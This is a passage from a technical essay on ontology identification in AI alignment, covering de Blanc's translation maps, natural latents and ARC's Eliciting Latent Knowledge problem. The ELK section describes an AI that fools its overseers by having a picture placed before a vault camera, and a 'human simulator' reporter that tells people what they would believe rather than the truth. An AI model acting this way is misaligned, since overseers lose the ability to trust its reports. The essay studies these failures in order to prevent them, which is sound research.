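    0  1  0.503  0  0            0  0.715  0      0
    0  0  0.496  1  0            0  0.270  0.283  0
    0  0  0      0  1            0  0      0.715  0
                                 0  0      0      1
```

φ maps the two cells at each end to the old cells in the same positions relative to that end, and it maps the new middle cell about half to old cell 2 and half to old cell 3. The translated utility is U∘φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still stand at the right end. The sensor term rules out stopping one cell earlier, though that is how far the agent expected to walk. A map that sent new cell 4 to old cell 4 would predict the reading "right end" with certainty, but the true reading there is "neither", so the penalty would be infinite.

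The maps are much less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 3. φ maps cell 3 to old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, T₀ᴿ moves these to old cells 3 and 4, and ψ translates back. This gives new cell 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or 36%, although moving right from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 4. De Blanc describes both round trips, φψ and ψφ, as close to doing nothing. This overstates the accuracy of the second, because translating new cell 3 to the old ontology and back returns cell 3 only 28% of the time.

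These errors don't affect a goal at the end of the corridor, but they would affect other goals. If the designers had wanted the agent in old cell 3, the translated utility would be (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), and the agent would go to new cell 4. That is right if they meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "the third cell from the left". Both descriptions fit old cell 3, and U doesn't record which one the designers meant.

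De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. A household described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so nobody could write out its matrices.

### Two states that can change places

Even with unlimited computing power, the method has a limit. Suppose the old ontology has a state "real diamond" with utility 1 and a state "fake diamond" with utility 0. Both produce the same sensor readings, every action leads out of them in the same way, and every action leads into them with the same probabilities. Let P be the matrix that swaps these two states and leaves the others alone. Then

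PT₀ˣP = T₀ˣ for every action x, and A₀P = A₀.

Now replace φ with Pφ and ψ with ψP. The two terms that make predictions about the new ontology stay the same, because

(ψP)T₀ˣ(Pφ) = ψT₀ˣφ and A₀(Pφ) = A₀φ.

In the terms for predictions about the old ontology, φT₁ˣψ becomes PφT₁ˣψP, which has the same entries with two rows and two columns swapped. The same swap leaves T₀ˣ unchanged, so the divergence is a sum of the same numbers in a different order. The same applies to A₁ψP and A₀. The total score is unchanged, but the translated utility changes from U∘φ to U∘(Pφ), which assigns fake diamonds the value of real ones.

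The smallest example has these two states and one action, "wait", which changes nothing. The new ontology also has two states, and they behave identically. Matching "real" with either new state gives a perfect score of 0, but the translated utility is (1, 0) for new state 1 and (0, 1) for new state 2. Splitting every state evenly scores 4 ln 2, or about 2.8, which is worse than either definite match. The random starting point would determine which of the two matches hill-climbing finds.

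The condition on moves into the two states also matters. If, in both ontologies, 90% of stones from a certain shop were real, swapping the states would give a prediction of 10% and worsen the score. But the agent could not have learned the 90% figure from experience, since nothing it observes depends on it, so somebody would have had to supply it.

A better measure of distance would not solve this, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, and the swap leaves that structure unchanged. Averaging the two maps would make real and fake diamonds each worth one half, so the agent would be indifferent between making one or the other.

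A difference that this agent cannot detect with its sensors and actions may still matter to people. A customer with a better instrument, for example, may still want a real diamond. The household robot could eventually distinguish the person asleep on the sofa from the unconscious one, because the sleeper wakes up, but a humiliation that nobody mentions may never affect anything the robot can observe.

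### The same map for a different purpose

Hoare's commuting square has an exact counterpart here. If the new ontology is the concrete side and the old one the abstract side, his equation becomes

φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ for every action x

and agreement on the sensor readings becomes A₁ = A₀φ. A map that satisfies both is a probabilistic abstraction function. Data refinement and ontology identification both need such a structure-preserving map.

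De Blanc's score is stricter than these equations because it also requires a map ψ from the old ontology back to the new one. Suppose the old ontology has one state, "diamond", and the new one distinguishes two kinds of diamond that never turn into each other. Mapping both kinds to "diamond" satisfies the equations exactly. But ψ can't determine which kind an old diamond was, so the score can't fall below 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. A programmer wouldn't count this as an error, since six different lists can represent the same set of three guests, and the set doesn't have to show which list was used.

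In refinement, a programmer designs the concrete side and proves that the map is correct. If the conditions of He, Hoare and Sanders fail, the programmer can change the code. In ontology identification, the concrete side is a world-model that the agent learned, and someone has to discover the map. A programmer whose code has five cells where the specification has four could delete one, but the agent can't, because the corridor it models has five.

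The choice of map also matters more in ontology identification than in a refinement proof. Any two simulation relations that prove a refinement are equally good, but the translated utility U∘φ depends on the map φ, so two maps with the same score can make the agent do opposite things, as with the diamonds.

### Chimpanzees, carbon-14 and death

Sometimes no map is uniquely correct, because the new ontology contains things the old concept never had to classify. Arbital uses the example of "person". Somebody who has only met humans and rocks can sort everything into persons and non-persons. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can consider a chimpanzee, which has empathy and can plan but has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. They may know every fact about its brain and still not know how much to care about it. If they redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and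 abilities, the new definition determines the answer, even if they didn't think about chimpanzees when they wrote it.

Redrawing the category is therefore a value judgement. The diamond maximizer faces the same choice when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Diamonds made of carbon-14 count if the agent redefines carbon as "six protons", but not if it also requires six neutrons. No experiment can show which definition the designers' goal requires.

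A translation such as U∘φ would still assign a value to a chimpanzee. Suppose φ sends "chimpanzee" to "person" with probability 0.7, so a chimpanzee is worth 0.7 of a person. That number would reflect how well the old model of a person predicts the chimpanzee's movements and the agent's sensor readings. If the designers added a microphone, the absence of speech would make the match worse and chimpanzees might lose value, even though the agent's ability to hear is not a good reason to care less about an animal.

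Not every translation involves such a judgement. Arbital suggests separating out a formal part, such as how to redefine carbon if it had only one isotope, and asking the programmers about borderline cases. That seems sensible, but the agent has to find the programmers before it can ask them. If its old model described them as made of carbon atoms and its new one contains only quantum fields, finding them requires solving the same translation problem.

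People have also had to redraw categories in this way. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition worked as long as a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. Surgery made it possible for the first to occur without the other two, and people now generally define death as brain death. Franklin and colleagues call such a separation model splintering. They propose extending the concept while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, with continual retraining to keep it up to date.

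This describes the aim well but doesn't settle the hard choice. When a heart can stop without the brain dying, a definition of death can keep only one of the two as its criterion, so somebody must decide which was more important. Franklin and colleagues think that only mathematically formalised concepts are safe from splintering. That helps little with a definition like that of diamond, in which "carbon atom" may change its meaning even though "four" will not.

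Spizzirri's argument that AI systems change what value concepts mean also applies here, because an encoding can't contain a distinction that didn't exist when it was made. U may have one state where people later need two, and φ then gives both cases the same value until somebody supplies a reason to separate them.

### Later formal work

Several later papers make parts of the problem more precise. AIXI could only pursue what it perceived. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, instead studies agents that never perceive their reward directly but can estimate it at any moment through an experiment, which may use up resources. The reward is no longer a function of past observations. The post defines this kind of reward function in two equivalent ways and proves a bound on the agent's regret, the amount it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Such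 an agent could want diamonds that it isn't looking at. But if no experiment can distinguish a real diamond from a fake, the two must have the same reward, so the theory doesn't cover the case behind the swap.

Lang and Forré's ontology translation, unlike de Blanc's map, has no condition on how states change over time.

A different approach is to ask which concepts any good model must contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, which means that once its value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy if X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. A latent with both properties is a natural latent.

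Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent in Alice's model is a function of any latent Bob uses. X₁ and X₂ each reveal the value of Alice's latent, so they share that information, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, in two batches of 1,000. The two batches almost always have the same majority result. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that somebody who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

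Temperature is a more useful example because de Blanc introduces ontological crises with an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics. Separate parts of a gas in equilibrium all have the same temperature, which can be measured from any of them, and once it is known the parts are nearly independent of one another. So if a new theory makes the same predictions about those parts and explains how they are connected, its latent variables approximately determine the temperature, even if the theory contains no classical atoms.

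The theorem requires both models to agree about X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other things. An ontological crisis often begins with a wrong prediction, such as one about where three steps to the right lead in the corridor. The guarantee doesn't cover the part of the world where the models disagree. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

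Whether a stone is diamond may well be a natural latent, since a chip from either end would reveal it. No chip would reveal an undetectable fake, so redundancy fails in that case. Harm is probably a mixed case. A broken arm shows in an X-ray, in how the person moves and in what they say, so any good model of the household would probably have to represent it. A humiliation that the person hides from everyone has no such redundant evidence, so a new world-model could leave it out and still predict the robot's observations just as well.

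## Whether the link can be learned, and whether it is needed

If nobody can write the map from an AI system's world-model to human concepts, training might produce one. The system would learn to answer questions in ordinary words, and the household robot's developers could ask it whether anybody was being harmed. But it is hard to get honest answers about events that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem, usually called ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment.

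### A diamond on camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery and sensors, including a camera. A predictor uses the camera's recording so far to predict what the camera will show next if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the system could choose one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera.

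To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its computation should reflect the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues propose a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The developers train it on cases where a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does something nobody understands.

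Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. Write ω for everything the people see, which is the video and the list of actions, and q for a question about it. The predictor's world-model gives probabilities P′ to possible courses of events s′ in its own terms. The people's world-model gives probabilities P to courses of events s in theirs. The function Answer turns beliefs in human terms into a reply. The two reporters compute

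intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

imitating answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

The correspondence c maps the predictor's courses of events to human ones, so it is an abstraction function with the predictor's states on the concrete side. For instance, the predictor might record what is at every point (x, y, z), while people only distinguish between "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". The function c finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which of these places contains it. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that uses c in this way the direct translator. The reporter that gives the imitating answer is the human simulator, which doesn't use c but works out what people would conclude from the same video and actions.

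If the thief uses the picture, the list of actions leads the predictor to give a 99% chance that the diamond is gone, so the direct translator answers "no". People who see a diamond on the screen and don't understand the actions might put the chance of a theft at 0.1%, so the human simulator answers "yes". In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so both reporters give the same answers. If a person labels a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

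The human simulator also defines a map from the predictor's states to human ones, taking each state to what people would see and then to what they would believe. So two candidate abstraction functions agree on every case that people can check but disagree when a picture has been placed in front of the camera. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that the human simulator is one of many wrong reporters, since any reporter that can answer the training questions through its own reasoning also fits the training data.

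This problem is in one respect easier than finding harm, because Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with unambiguous answers. For example, a diamond in a thief's bag isn't in the vault under any sensible definition. But their standard is demanding, since they reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible predictor for which it might produce the wrong reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

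### Better training data

One way to separate the reporters is to train on cases that observers get wrong, with labels from somebody who knows the truth. A human operator could run the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

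But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. Such a reporter would pass this training and still fail when the AI exploited an effect in transistors that no person understands.

AI assistants could help people learn about such effects. Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample even when they assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the AI, and within that limit the predictor may have learned things that nobody has managed to explain.

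A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the change to people's world-model that most improves their predictions. The best model it finds may no longer contain anything called "diamond" or "thief". People would then have excellent predictions without knowing which part of the model represents the diamond, which is the ontology identification problem again. The report compares this to receiving the code of a simulation we live in. We might quickly recognise the right correspondence once we found it, but a training method needs an account of how we would do so.

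Hidden cameras don't solve the problem either. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains that a reporter could predict the readings of all the sensors and work out what a person would conclude from them. It wouldn't need to know exactly which sensors there are, because it could include the predicted reading of any sensor that might exist.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

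Since better data may not be enough, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that affects the human simulator more than the direct translator. An obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only c, and perhaps only the part of c that concerns diamonds. But c can grow while the human model stays the same size. If the human model takes a billion bits to describe, the penalty favours the direct translator only until c needs more than a billion bits, which could happen with a larger predictor that uses less familiar concepts.

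A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator must infer what happened from the video, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for the human simulator, or if c has to search ten trillion variables for one diamond. The report leaves open whether well-chosen difficult questions could preserve the advantage.

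Because the predictor computes the video last, another penalty could favour reporters that read only earlier results. The counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor may not yet have determined whether the diamond will disappear, but it is already clear that people will believe it is there. A reporter that answers "yes" at this point reads less of the computation than an honest one.

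The direct translator also depends on the details of one predictor, while the human simulator works with any predictor that produces videos. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could store a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers when paired with any other. This would add little complexity to the simulator if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws might.

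The penalty closest to a refinement proof compares answers about related cases. Let t be a change that people can describe, such as turning the camera slightly. Write f for its effect in the human world-model and f′ for its effect in the predictor's. The right correspondence should satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

which is Hoare's commuting square with t as the operation. (Here c is the map, not a concrete state.) The human simulator's map can fail this test. Suppose turning the camera reveals the edge of the thief's picture. On the left, the camera turns first, people see the edge, and the map gives "tampering". On the right, the map first gives "real diamond", and turning a camera that points at a real diamond doesn't reveal a picture. The direct translator gives "tampering" on both sides.

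Developers need f′ to apply the test. If turning the camera is one of the system's actions, they can run the predictor again with that action added. Other changes may be hard to find among the predictor's variables unless developers already know part of c. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent under whatever checks people apply. This might take more computing time than honest reporting, so developers could penalize computing time. Christiano and colleagues argue against relying on this penalty, but they don't consider their argument conclusive.

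The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later invited other people to suggest solutions, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* still describes the worst case as unsolved. Some entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by its similarity to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses this approach and a counterexample, an obfuscated human simulator whose computation no longer looks like such a model.

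### Looking inside the computation

More recent theory gives another reason not to rely on correct answers in training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. They conclude that standard tests can't sufficiently assure safety, and that researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes the structure of the network.

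Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit is a small, real example of the same ambiguity. Labels from conversations with rivals resolved the ambiguity there, but nobody can supply such labels in the hard cases of ELK.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a newer approach. The aim is to estimate from a network's weights how often it will cause a catastrophe, even if no test has ever produced one, and then to train the network until the estimate is low enough. The estimator should be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on unchecked inputs behaving like checked ones. Training a reporter on easy questions does rely on this.

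An example from number theory shows the difference. Give each whole number from 1 to 2³⁰ a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and estimate the average. Suppose the values of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 30. Ordinary sampling divides 30 by 1,000 and estimates 0.03. A mechanistic estimator can instead assume that the values average zero and are unrelated to one another. The 1,000 known values then don't change the expected value of the rest, which stays at zero, so the estimator divides 30 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000003.

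If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimator needs advice about the structure it has missed. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does, when accuracy is averaged over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights. The researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn such structure into advice.

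A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it, so a picture held in front of the lens would be an unusual cause of the same image. Detecting that difference might expose the thief without a full correspondence c. But according to the Alignment Research Center researcher, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

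The newer approach also needs a function that scores outputs or states of the world. That function has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Even with a perfect estimator, the robot's developers would therefore still have to connect "harm" to whatever the estimator measures.

### Information that the dataset doesn't contain

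One argument holds that a method for learning the right reporter from a limited set of labelled cases would be suspiciously powerful. A reporter is conservative if it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", and helpful if it also answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people can label. If the method always produces a conservative and helpful reporter, developers can add the new "yes" cases to the training data and run the method again.

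Each round adds at least one correct case. As long as developers can find predictors that compute something useful about the remaining cases, the process can stop only when no "yes" case is left. (With infinitely many cases, it might never stop.) A narrow dataset would then be enough to settle cases far beyond those it contains.

Some of these cases would require a decision about what the question means. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, is as good as the original. The difference depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the training data contained only answers to plain factual questions, so it is unclear where the method would have got its information about values. The argument's proponents haven't derived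 a formal contradiction, but they think this problem points towards an impossibility result.

One reply is that the information came from the assumptions. Anyone who assumes that every case has a true answer, and that the method always generalises to it, has already assumed that the method will treat the mirrored dog correctly. Prior knowledge helped in a similar way in Lang and Forré's example of Alice's stories, where a known link between two of her weights replaced a missing rating.

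Another reply is that the reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could call the mirrored dog "ambiguous", and a planner could choose only plans in which the dog is clearly healthy. ELK was only ever about the many cases, including the thief's picture, that people can't label from the video even though the answer is unambiguous.

Proponents of the argument respond that knowing when to stop also requires values. Moving a dog across the room or turning it round is harmless, but mirroring it is fatal, and a person who has never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to exclude mirroring. This is a good objection to a guarantee that covers every possible case, but a weaker one to a reporter that refuses to answer whenever a case is very unlike its training data. Such a reporter would also refuse in many harmless cases, though. In either version, the labels alone don't determine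 the concept, so the method must also rely on assumptions about generalisation.

### Goals in human terms

Some researchers hold that every proposal for aligning AI systems needs an answer to ontology identification. Their argument is easiest to see for a system that acts on a model of human values. What people value is defined over states as people describe them, so it is a function U_H from human states to numbers. The AI needs a function U_A from the states in its own world-model to numbers. The two fit together only through a translation τ from the AI's states to human ones:

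U_A = U_H ∘ τ

This has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility. John Wentworth calls a closely related difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things in their own world-models, such as a friend's happiness, and an AI system needs to know what, if anything, these correspond to in the world.

Training with human feedback implicitly uses a translation from a video to what people think is happening in it, although it seems to avoid τ because the reward model scores videos directly. This translation is the human simulator's map. Better psychology wouldn't remove the need for τ either, because even a perfect theory of human preferences would supply only U_H.

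If this position is right, methods that look unrelated should fail in a similar way, by producing results that people approve of only because of what they can see. The simulated hand in front of the ball and the chatbots that recommended unsuitable televisions both did this. But these cases are limited evidence for a mismatch between concepts. White lines on the screen fixed the first problem and hindsight reduced the second, so the evaluators lacked information rather than an understanding of what it means to grasp a ball or have 8K resolution.

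A sceptic can compare ontology identification to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does well on all conceivable problems. These theorems rarely help anyone build a learner, because real problems have regularities that learners can exploit. Systems might likewise learn the right translation by default. People who consider ontology identification a real problem reply that machine learning has produced many examples of good generalisation, but not comparable evidence that systems learn the right translation where people can't check it.

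Another objection is that a sufficiently general model of human error could include τ. If somebody praises the thief's picture, the model could describe them as wanting a real diamond but having a bias towards convincing videos. This changes how developers divide up the problem, but they still have to find out what the person takes the video to show.

The argument is less clearly decisive for systems that don't fully model human values. A robot that accepts correction might need to understand only a few instructions, such as "stop". It would still need a translation for those instructions, though a much smaller one than for everything people care about.

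### Concepts that learners share

The translation would be short if the AI already used human concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done most to develop, the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so very different learners should arrive at many of the same concepts. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) builds on this idea by proposing that researchers first learn enough about abstraction to make interpretability reliable, then look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target, and then redirect the system's search towards it.

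The theorem on natural latents is the most precise support for this hypothesis, but it covers only concepts that any one of several separate observations would reveal. A more informal argument is that training a language model to predict what people write about injuries, threats and apologies strongly favors representing the distinctions people make between them. The model would then learn something close to the concept of harm without any special training.

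If the hypothesis is right, a few labels should be enough to find a concept, a probe fitted to one kind of data should work on others, and the translation shouldn't become much more complex as systems improve. Some results fit these predictions. Language models distinguished a normal dose of Tylenol from an overdose without any mention of danger, and models often judged harmful prompts correctly even when probes on their activations failed. But those failures show that a few labels may not pick out the right concept even when the model seems to have it.

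The Tylenol result is also limited because the Jacobian lens looks for directions that correspond to words. It is therefore good at finding human concepts, but it can't show how much of the computation uses concepts that people have no word for. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also shows that a sufficiently flexible map can find almost any concept in almost any network.

The argument from human text also has a gap. Text records what people believed and chose to write, so a model can predict it by representing what people would call harm, which is what the human simulator computes. People don't write about harms they overlook. Christiano and colleagues expect that, as language models surpass human abilities, it may become less clear whether a model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

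Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI alignment, is much more doubtful. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* reconstructs an argument for his view from the deliberately extreme assumption that human concepts have no faithful and robust translation into the system's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit into the system. It would then be impossible to give the system human values in full.

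A system that models everything as quantum fields could still predict when a real person would approve of something by modelling that person as a physical object. Without a real person to predict, it would have to rely on a learned substitute, which might match the person only in familiar situations. On this view, we should expect good behaviour in tests and unexpected behaviour after a large change. We should also expect translations to become longer and less reliable as systems become more capable.

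Christiano and colleagues fall between these two positions. They think a clean mismatch in physics, such as an AI that knows only atoms or strings, is a useful example but unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the computation don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. Existing evidence can't show whether the hypothesis or its critics are right, because it comes from systems trained largely on human data and from cases that people could check. A more informative experiment would use cases where the truth differs from appearances, and measure how complex a translation has to be and whether that complexity grows with the system's abilities.

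Even a perfect translation into human terms leaves things out. Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants, meaning they do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. A disease spreads that these humans could have stopped if they had spent time learning about the world. Similarly, c would leave out any machine too small or strange for people to have a concept of it. One reply is that such machines matter only if they have effects that people understand, such as illness, and an honest reporter could describe those effects. This works if the system predicts the effects far enough ahead.

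### Leaving people out of the specification

Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, would prefer to leave people out of the top-level specification entirely. He works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. From this point of view, human values resemble an old, badly documented program because nobody designed them to be easy to formalise. If a specification has 100 separate concerns and every pair can interact, a proof may have to cover about 10,000 cases, and each adds another chance of a mistake.

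He also has a philosophical reason. Life has many levels, from molecules through organisms to societies, and he doesn't see why the level of individual humans should have special status. Many people will reject this reason because they want AI systems to protect humans in particular, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on it.

That argument rests on end-to-end verification, which *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains. A computer system has several layers, including a program, a compiler that translates it into machine code, and a processor. Each pair of neighbouring layers needs a specification of what one can expect from the other. Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a 100-element list. The programmer assumes this returns a safe default value, while the compiler assumes it never happens and may even remove safety checks. Separate proofs of the program and the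 compiler could both succeed even though the combination is unsafe.

If one proof covers all the layers, a disagreement that matters for the final result makes the proof fail. An auditor then has to trust only the specifications at the top and bottom. Researchers have built systems this way, including an internet-controlled lightbulb with a proof that covers all its digital parts. A later project verified the software of a garage-door opener that accepts commands only from the holder of a secret key.

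Chlipala suggests treating a model of people as one of the middle layers. An AI system could build a detailed model of people and prove that using it serves some simpler goal. If the model contained a serious mistake, the proof would fail. The model's role is similar to that of the simulation relation R in a refinement proof, which appears in the intermediate lines but not in the last one.

But the top layer still needs a correct specification. For the lightbulb, it can describe which messages should switch the light on, and a user can see whether the light is on. For the household robot, the specification would have to protect the residents without mentioning them. A limit on the force of the robot's arm is easy to state and perhaps to prove, but it allows the robot to hand a child a bottle of bleach. Proving that the robot follows a rule that doesn't mention people doesn't show that the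 rule prevents harm, because that depends on facts about people. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* agrees with Smith that a proof doesn't close the gap between the world and the specification.

This position predicts that engineers will find simple top-level goals that protect people when met. They sometimes can for narrow systems, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. Memory safety, which concerns how parts of a program share a computer's memory, is also encouraging. Engineers don't need a general definition of it if they can prove that the whole program gives the right results, which works because they have already agreed what those results are. The lightbulb and the garage door are evidence that a specification can omit middle layers, but not that a suitable top layer exists for a robot that lives with people.

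A less radical way to reduce the problem is to leave difficult judgements to the people concerned. The Alignment Research Center researcher favours an AI that keeps its users safe, helps them learn about the world, and defers to their future selves on hard questions. Christiano and colleagues similarly hope that honest answers to mundane questions would be enough to choose between plans. Such a system wouldn't need a complete theory of human values. But it would still have to determine whether its users were safe and whether it was influencing their later judgement, so it would need part of the translation.
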